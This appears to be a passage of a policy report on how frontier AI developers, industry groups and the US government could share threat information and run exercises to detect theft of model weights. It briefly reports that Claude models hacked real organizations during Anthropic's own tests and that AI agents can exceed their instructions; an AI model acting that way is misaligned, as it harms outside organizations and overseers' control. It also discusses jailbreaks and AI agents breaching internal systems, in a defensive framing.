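The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories of information to share: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Threats are attempts to access a model without permission or tamper with it. A threat report might describe a suspected attacker or give indicators of compromise, and a warning about state hackers trying to copy model weights would fall in this category. Capabilities of concern are a model's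 own dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

Members may use shared information only for nine safety or security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company that hears about a jailbreak from a rival may test and repair its own safeguards, but may not use the report to win over the rival's customers.

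The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance and test data for prompts that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It has not said how many reports members sent, or described a case in which one member's warning exposed an intruder at another. The Forum's statements provide about as much evidence as the E-ISAC's testimonials.

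Rivals seem willing to share information when they have a common opponent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to help detect distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities from its answers. An attacker might spread thousands of questions over many accounts at each company so no single account looks unusual. If the companies compare internet addresses or payment details, they may find that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

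But a developer loses little by admitting that someone copied its model this way, because the copier only used a service open to customers. Admitting that an intruder got close to the model weights is much more embarrassing, and the Forum has not published an example of a member reporting such an intrusion.

### CISA's playbook and the planned AI-ISAC

The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (CISA, 2025), released on January 14, 2025, explains how AI developers and companies that use AI can voluntarily share information about incidents. CISA developed it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where it plans defenses with companies and other governments, and drew partly on tabletop exercises with AI companies.

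The playbook did not create a new organization or a duty to report. Developers that follow it still depend on CISA to analyze the information they share and warn others. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that CISA was trying to replace staff it had lost.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a permanent AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry such as water or finance.

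In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a memo on the center was still "pre-decisional" and officials were considering several options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He did not know of a launch date. By early December, more than sixteen months after the plan came out, there was no public sign of a launch.

The government opened a different exchange in the meantime. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a Treasury-run body that collects reports of software flaws found with AI tools, so they can be fixed before attackers find them. It was already receiving reports by July 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services.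 The developers mainly contribute a tool for finding weaknesses in other people's software. This may make a hospital safer, but developers do not learn from the exchange who has broken into each other's networks.

Andersen had wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that the industry would not feel it needed a parallel group. Six months later, an alliance linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would share intelligence on threats involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

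### A new center or the existing ones

The IT-ISAC, the sharing center for information technology companies, thinks the AI-ISAC is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of an attacker's tools, and that others, such as phishing and custom malware, have no ISACs of their own. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The government can already send the existing centers any intelligence it has on attacks that use AI, and the centers also share with one another through a national council.

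This argument is convincing for attacks carried out with AI, because a utility that receives a well-written phishing email needs the same help whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI developers. Most members of existing centers hold nothing like model weights, so a report on how an intruder searched for weights would be of little use to them.

The AI-ISAC might have the same problem. Under the Action Plan, its purpose is to share information on AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". A developer is unlikely to tell hospitals and water companies how close an attacker came to obtaining its model weights.

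Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, also prefers to build on what exists. He told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum and the IT-ISAC both run channels that a new center might compete with, but the AI-ISAC's own history supports their point about delay.

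In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a new center where government and AI companies would jointly analyze threats. She is mainly concerned with misuse of models, especially in biology. The most important threat information in that field is highly classified, and industry and government have no established way to share it, a gap that existing cybersecurity channels would not fill.

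Much of this disagreement arises because people have different threats in mind. For the theft of model weights, a small group of developers seems the best place to start, because its members can understand each other's reports and face the same attackers. The group would still need a route to the intelligence agencies, which may know things about those attackers that companies can't find out.

### The host and the regulator

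Companies are likely to tell a threat-sharing body less if its host can punish them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying a narrow jailbreak had prompted it. The company restored access at the end of the month after reaching an agreement with the government.

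Forum members share information about jailbreaks, among other things. A lawyer at any of the six could now reasonably ask whether a jailbreak report that reaches a Commerce office might lead to the next order. Hersman finds that trust between the government and AI companies is low, and that the two sides had to improvise their rules in June.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that joining a sharing group should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then limit what they share. The Forum has an interest in this position, since it is funded by the companies that would have to report. But experience in the electricity sector partly supports the argument, because some utilities' lawyers still advised caution ten years after NERC separated the E-ISAC from its enforcement staff.

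Regulators nevertheless need to know about serious incidents, because a stolen model can harm people who had no dealings with the company that lost it. The Forum's solution is for companies to share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily, and to report defined incidents to an authority. Utilities already distinguish in a similar way between voluntary E-ISAC reports and those that CIP-008 requires.

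The Forum worries mostly that overly broad definitions will produce more reports than officials can handle, though it also warns against vague ones. Under CIP-008, vague definitions meant that officials received almost no reports. A rule for AI developers could avoid this by specifying an event that an auditor can verify, such as an outsider gaining access to any system that stores model weights, even if nothing appears to be missing.

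### The carriers' center

American telecommunications carriers are more like AI developers than utilities are. There are only a few large carriers, and several compete for the same customers. The Chinese state hacking group Salt Typhoon has also infiltrated nine telecommunications providers, according to IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*.

On May 19, 2026, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC. The companies' security chiefs form its board, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). Valerie Moon, a former FBI and CISA official, runs it day to day.

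Its most important rule keeps government agencies out of the discussions. The carriers have had another sharing center since 1984, but it operates within CISA. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had shared too little there, holding back data on activity that seemed minor but was connected to something bigger. He said companies spend longer reviewing what they share when officials are in the channel. The new center plans to let its members talk freely and then pass the useful findings to the government. It deals only with cybersecurity and leaves physical hazards to the older center.

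Clancy compares the C2 ISAC to a phone tree, in which one carrier describes what it is seeing and asks whether others see it too (Fierce Network's *Big 3 join cable in new cybersecurity collaboration*). In his best example, which predates the C2 ISAC, T-Mobile learned to recognize SIM boxes, devices that send spam calls and messages through a phone network, and told other carriers what to look for. Those carriers then found and blocked SIM boxes on their own networks. A carrier often cannot investigate a SIM box alone, because the server that controls it may be on a rival's network.

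The C2 ISAC was due to begin work in June and has not published any results. It took more than a year to set up, even though the carriers already shared information informally and Clancy knew its chairman from their time in banking. AI developers have a head start because the Forum has already drawn up the legal terms.

| | E-ISAC | C2 ISAC | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 1,900 members and partners | 8 carriers | 6 developers |
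| Do members compete? | Rarely for the same customers | Many do | Yes |
| Host | NERC, which also enforces standards | Its own nonprofit | Its own nonprofit |
| Government agencies take part? | Yes | No, but they receive selected findings | No, though the Forum is exploring it |
| Published results | Testimonials without figures | None | General statements without figures |

Carriers have reason to cooperate because their networks connect to each other, so an attacker on one often leaves traces on the next. This hardly applies to AI developers, which are linked mainly through shared suppliers, such as cloud companies, chipmakers and the contractors who prepare training data. If hackers compromise one of these suppliers, several developers could see the same intruder, much as many utilities received the same malicious SolarWinds update.

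Both groups also leave out companies that attackers could choose instead. Clancy says the C2 ISAC won't be fully effective until more carriers join. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member of the Forum, but the Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member developers.

### The E-ISAC's features with six members

**Anonymity** is hardest to keep in a small group. When the E-ISAC removes a utility's name from a bulletin, the victim could be any of hundreds of companies. In a group of six, each recipient knows that it did not send the report itself, which leaves five candidates. If the report mentions a cloud provider that only two of the six use, each of the other four has an even chance of guessing the victim. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computers to other developers, so one of them may recognize an incident from its own data center. It would then know that a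 customer that is also a rival had been hacked.

Analysts at a neutral center could restore some of this protection by comparing reports privately. Each member would send them the hostile addresses it had seen, and the analysts would contact only the members whose lists overlapped. Members would still have to trust the analysts even if they scrambled the addresses before sending them, because the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer can quickly scramble every one of them and see which results match those the members sent.

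Otherwise, members have to accept that the others will probably work out who was hacked, and rely on rules about how members may use that knowledge, such as the Forum's nine permitted uses. These rules would be hard to enforce if a salesperson merely hinted to a customer that a rival had a security problem.

**Separation from enforcement** is easier for the Forum and the C2 ISAC because they have no enforcement staff, whereas NERC had to separate the E-ISAC from its own. The risk arises when such a center passes information to the government. An agency that receives reports from AI developers would have to keep those reports from its enforcement staff, as the E-ISAC's code does with NERC's. After the events of June, developers would probably want that protection written into law, since the next administration can change a policy. The 2015 sharing act already limits how regulators may use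 shared threat information, but it covers too little and may soon expire.

**A constant watch** would be affordable. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, or $250,000 for each of six developers. However, six companies might not produce enough reports to keep the analysts busy. Large developers already have security staff working around the clock, so a phone tree between them, as Clancy describes, might work nearly as well for less money.

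A fast warning helps more when the thief copies the weights slowly. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, and a warning that needs a day of editing arrives too late for the first victim. An intruder who limits the copying to a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice needs more than nine days, so a call from another developer on the third day could still stop most of the theft.

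**Funding by levy** would not transfer, because no one can impose a charge on AI developers the way NERC does on its industry. The Forum's members are among the richest companies in the world and have enough money to fund a center. But a US utility cannot stop paying NERC because it disagrees with the E-ISAC, whereas a developer can leave the Forum, which would then lose that developer's dues and reports. A center that depends on six members will also find it hard to criticize one of them for staying silent. A small levy set by Congress would make the center more independent, though developers might see the levy as the first step toward regulation.

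### What developers would have to tell one another

Suppose an intruder takes over the account of a contractor who prepares training data for several developers. At the first developer, the intruder moves from the contractor's labeling tool to the company's internal documents and searches them for the name of the system that stores the weights. The intruder then sends a small file out of the network to see whether anyone notices, and someone does.

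The company can most easily share the address that received the file, but the intruder can rent another one by the evening. The contractor's name is more useful, because other developers can check the same account that day. The most useful information is how someone with access to a labeling tool reached internal documents and what finally raised the alarm. This is also the hardest to share, because it shows rivals how the company is organized and reveals that a contractor's password was enough to reach those documents.

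State intelligence services also recruit people. A developer might suspect that a job applicant is using a false identity, or that an employee has accepted money from a foreign government. Warning the other five could keep them from hiring the same person, but a mistaken warning could ruin an innocent person's career and lead to a lawsuit. It would be safer for developers to share the pattern, such as a fake recruiting firm or identical references on several applications, and give suspects' names only to the FBI.

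Lawyers have other reasons for caution. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law. For example, if three developers agree to refuse the same customer, the customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott. Export rules can treat showing certain technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Meserole also wants to know when the government might have to disclose information a company shared voluntarily. Investigators may also ask a victim to keep quiet while they watch the intruder, as federal officials did at Littleton.

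A developer may also not want to help a rival. In the earlier example of ten companies, the sender of a report lost 5 and each of the others gained 1. With six companies and the same numbers, the five recipients together gain only what the sender loses, so sharing has no net benefit. A small group therefore needs each report to be worth more, which is plausible for AI developers because their systems and attackers are so similar. If each report is worth 3 to every recipient and all six companies report, each company gains 15 from the others' reports and loses 5 by sending its own, for a net gain of 10 that year. If the others would permanently stop sharing with a company that doesn't report, reporting is worthwhile as long as the company values next year's gain at more than a third of the same gain this year, down from five-ninths in the earlier example.

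This calculation leaves out competition, which could make a developer welcome a rival's losses. But the theft of a rival's model weights also harms the other developers. The thief gets a model that competes with theirs, and can remove its safeguards and use it to attack them. Also, even in a group of six, a company may be able to hide its incidents.

Developers could begin by sharing the reports that embarrass them least, such as those about failed break-ins, compromised suppliers and fake recruiters. The Forum could then publish annual counts, without naming anyone, of the threat reports members exchanged and of those that helped another member find or block an intruder.

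## Exercises and government-assisted monitoring for AI developers

AI developers can warn each other only about intrusions that someone has detected. Some developers have practiced their response in two short government exercises, but there is no public sign that developers have anything like CRISP to detect intrusions they miss.

### CISA's AI tabletops

On June 13, 2024, more than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to work through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. According to CyberScoop (2024), participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Palantir. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand watched.

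CISA did not disclose the details of the scenario. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that Clayton Romans, a CISA official, wanted the exercise to give new and experienced AI companies a common vocabulary. This aim is modest but sensible, because a developer that reports a "compromised model" could mean that someone has copied the weights, tampered with the training data or found a jailbreak, and each calls for a different response.

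Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers, hosted a second exercise later that year. Participants tested a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 people in total took part in the two exercises, so the second was roughly twice as large as the first unless many people attended both.

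CISA credits the players with shaping the finished playbook, so the exercises had some effect. But influencing a guide to sharing information does not show that the exercises improved defenses, and CISA does not seem to have published how quickly the players reached decisions or what mistakes they made. Its page on the series counts only these two exercises, and no developer seems to have described an exercise about stolen weights. Developers may well rehearse in private, as many large companies do.

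### A weight-theft exercise in GridEx form

GridEx players spend the last move restoring power. AI developers cannot get copied model weights back, so most of an exercise for them should cover the period before the copying finishes. It should test whether staff notice the transfer, who has the authority to stop it, and how long that takes.

A developer would still have decisions to make after a theft of its model's weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A thief with the weights of such a model could search other software for vulnerabilities. The developer, which would keep its own copy, could immediately give the makers of important programs extra access so that they can fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. This is the closest a developer could come to restoring service after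 a power outage, and it would go faster if someone had listed the programs in advance.

The example exercise below uses invented events. As in GridEx, each company's planners would adapt the injects. These leave out how the intruder gets in, because the players are practicing decisions and a detailed attack plan could help a real thief.

| Move | Sample inject | Decision | What an observer would record |
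|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | An intelligence agency says a foreign service wants the company's newest model, but not how it knows. Another developer reports trouble at a contractor both companies use. | Suspend the contractor's access and delay a training run, or wait to hear more? | Time until someone checks the contractor's accounts |
| 2. Detection | Twice as much data as usual is leaving the system that stores the weights. An engineer thinks it is a planned copy to a new data center. | Cut the connection now, or investigate first? | Share of the weights gone when the transfer stops |
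| 3. Extent | The transfer has stopped, but the logs go back only a week. The FBI asks the company to leave a second way in open so that agents can watch the intruder. | Assume that the thief has the whole model? Agree to the FBI's request? | Time until the government, the board and the other developers know |
| 4. Aftermath | An intelligence agency reports that someone abroad is running the model without its safeguards. | Whom to warn, what to tell the public, and whether to release the next model on schedule? | Time until the first software maker gets help |

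Move 2 contains the hardest decision. If a terabyte of weights is leaving at one gigabit per second, the company loses about 45% of the file during each hour of discussion. At a hundredth of that speed, it loses less than half a percent an hour, and the staff have time to call the engineer who might have scheduled the copy. Planners could run both versions to see whether the players work out the transfer speed before they start arguing.

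Cutting the connection may also interrupt service to customers. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, or about $2.3 million an hour, and would lose $1 billion from a theft. If an hour's interruption would prevent the theft, cutting the connection is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.23%, or one in 440. Few night-shift analysts would feel free to give up $2.3 million on a suspicion that is probably wrong. An exercise would show whether the company has given somebody the authority to do so, or whether staff can isolate the weights without interrupting service.

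AI developers also have to watch for their own AI agents exceeding their instructions, a problem less familiar to utilities. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes Anthropic's July disclosure that its Claude models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during the company's own tests. If a company lets AI agents move files, an analyst who sees an odd transfer has to consider whether an intruder, a careless employee or an errant agent caused it.

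In Move 3, the players should also distinguish theft of the weights from unauthorized use of the model. Outsiders gained access to Mythos without permission in April 2026, according to Fortune. The developer can stop outsiders from using a model that runs on its own computers by closing the account, but this doesn't work once they have the weights.

This exercise would be easier to measure than GridEx because there are so few developers that six observers could cover every member of the Frontier Model Forum. The organizers could publish the median time to stop the transfer and repeat the move a year later.

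A developer could object that its security staff have more urgent work, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. This is a good argument against a two-day event with months of planning, but a weaker one against an afternoon exercise. If each of the six sent 15 people for four hours, taking part would require 360 hours of staff time in total.

### Live tests with a worthless file

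Only a live test, like those in Liberty Eclipse, shows whether staff can spot the transfer and cut it off. Utilities need a separate grid for such tests, but AI developers could test their working systems with a file of random numbers the size of a real model, which would be worthless to anyone who copied it. Testers would store the file beside the weights, under the same controls, and try to copy it out without warning the staff who watch for theft.

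The test carries some risk, because a real intruder could use any opening the testers create. A few managers would have to know about the test and be ready to stop it. The controls must also treat the random file exactly like a model, or the test will measure something else.

A few tests would not prove much. If staff catch all ten test attempts, the company can be 95% confident only that they would catch at least 74% of similar attempts (0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05). If they catch 30 out of 30, that minimum rises to about 90%. These results apply only to attacks like the testers', and a state may use methods the testers have never seen.

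### The Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic has had one unscheduled live test of its security. On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral, founded months earlier by four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, was working under Anthropic's vulnerability program, which allows outside researchers to look for and report weaknesses.

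The agents got in through third-party software used for tasks such as sales and personnel. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

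*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*, gives more of Anthropic's account. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break directly into Anthropic's software, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the program's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral's draft describes a serious mismatch between new attack capabilities and the defenses around the country's most sensitive technology.

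Both companies have a commercial interest in their version, because Anthropic's customers want to know that it is secure and Cathedral sells security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* that Cathedral builds offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that connecting outside applications creates this risk for companies generally, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

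The public accounts give the least detail about detection, which matters most for theft. A spokesperson said in a statement that Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*), and the company cut off access the same day. This is more specific than anything the Frontier Model Forum has published about detecting intruders. But it is unclear how long the agents had been inside before the first alarm, or what share of their activity the monitoring missed. Staff might also have reacted more slowly if Cathedral had not come forward. In a scheduled test, observers could have recorded the times of entry, detection and response.

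A CRISP sensor might well have missed the intrusion, because sales and personnel software often runs on the supplier's computers, outside the customer's firewall. Although nobody reached the weights, salary details and internal messages could help a foreign intelligence service choose which employee to bribe or impersonate.

### Attackers that companies cannot stop alone

A startup with AI agents is a much weaker attacker than a major intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 3 against criminal gangs and many insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, which the report compares to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. Level 5 should stop most of the most capable states'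 top-priority operations, which the report describes as involving up to 1,000 experts, several years and as much as $1 billion.

A developer can do a good deal alone, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people read them, and hiring outsiders to attack its systems. But RAND argues that reaching security level 5 would probably take years and require help from the national security agencies. The strongest states use methods that nobody has published, so a company can't test its defenses against them. These states can also recruit employees or tamper with equipment on its way to a data center. Intelligence agencies know some of these methods from using them or from catching others who did.

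The US government has promised some help of this kind. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the intelligence agencies are to work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. The NSA has also offered free services to companies with Defense Department contracts, including scans for exposed equipment and a filter that blocks connections to known hostile sites. For an eligible developer, these services may be the closest existing equivalent to CRISP.

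### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security on June 2, 2026. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among the order's policy aims. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the main element for developers, a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and help choose those partners.

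The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A May draft had set the early access period at up to 90 days. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the signed order ruled out a mandatory license.

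The order allows early access only with protections against hackers and insiders. These protections matter because sharing a model with another organization may give thieves another place to attack. But they cover the government's access to the model and do not make the developer's own data center harder to break into.

The framework may contain more on security, but the public cannot check. The White House finalized it in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unanswered questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

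Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warns that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep the agencies involved away from its network. But contact with them could also help, since an NSA official who knows which models are coming is more likely to recognize intelligence about an attempt to steal one.

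### A CRISP for AI developers

Suppose five developers joined a program modeled on CRISP. Pooling their data would add fairly little. In the earlier example, the chance of detection was only 23% with five participants and reached 95% with 60, and there are not 60 frontier developers. Classified intelligence depends much less on the number of participants. If an agency already knew the server behind 30% of attempted thefts, and the victim's sensor recorded every connection to it, the program could detect 30% of attempts even with one participant. (These figures are invented too.)

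A slow theft would be hard for sensors at the network border to detect by volume alone, because a developer sends answers to customers all day. If it sends out 50 terabytes a day and an intruder takes nine days to copy one terabyte, the theft adds about 0.2% to the traffic. Sensors could still expose the connection by matching it to a hostile address, but only if an agency knew that address.

Traffic around the systems that store the weights should be more regular, much like traffic in a substation. Only certain machines need to read a whole model, so a sensor there could raise an alarm whenever data goes to an unfamiliar destination. But the sensor's records would also show where the weights are, roughly how large the model is and perhaps when training ended, which is information that spies and competitors would want.

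Many of the machines also belong to cloud companies, which would have to help install the sensors and may be the developer's rivals.

In CRISP, companies send their data to the government, which compares it with a secret list of **classified indicators**. The government could instead put the list in a sealed machine at the developer's site that would check the developer's traffic and report only matches. The developer would share much less information, but the agency would have to trust that nobody at the site could open the machine or work out the list by sending test connections past it. An agency might therefore supply only the indicators whose exposure it could tolerate.

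**Cleared staff** would be necessary when the government cannot reduce a warning to an address and a range of dates. A developer would need about five to keep one on duty at all times, and a room where they could discuss classified information. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a US clearance, so the person who best understands the affected system might not be allowed to hear the warning. The Department of Energy's record with energy companies also suggests that clearances alone would not solve the problem.

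Network monitoring also misses whatever happens off the network. For example, traffic sensors are not designed to find hidden microphones. Tangermann reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested a man they accuse of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI.

### Trusting the government as observer

Developers would reasonably ask what else officials might do with the data. A company would see another dispute like the one over Anthropic's withdrawn models differently if officials already held its traffic records. Foreign customers might also object to an American intelligence agency seeing when and how often they connect, even if the sensor recorded no content.

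The records might not be safe with the government, either. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. The Next Web (2026) discusses a disputed account of a test in which Mythos got into US classified systems within hours. The article treats the test as a demonstration of speed and not as evidence of a real breach, but a developer could still hesitate to store a description of its defenses on government systems.

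Some of these risks are manageable. Developers could keep ownership of their data, as CRISP participants do, and disconnect the sensor at any time. A national laboratory could analyze the records under a law that forbids their use in export control or other enforcement. Each developer could also receive a list of the searches analysts had run on its data, with any secret addresses removed. A future administration might get around such rules, but doing so unnoticed would be harder.

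Government help could benefit even the largest developers, although Google and Microsoft have their own threat intelligence teams and would probably gain less than OpenAI or Anthropic. CRISP was reporting on Volt Typhoon months before Microsoft described the group publicly, and governments can run informants inside a foreign intelligence service, which no company can lawfully do.

A trial could start with two developers and last a year. It could use the test suggested earlier for CRISP, in which some machines contact servers on the government's list and others contact servers on no list. If the analysts caught most of the first group and almost none of the second, developers would know that the monitoring relied on existing intelligence and that they still had to find unfamiliar attackers themselves. The testers should also measure how long each warning takes to reach someone who can cut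 the connection, because an alert that spends three days in a classified system would arrive too late to stop a copy that takes two hours.
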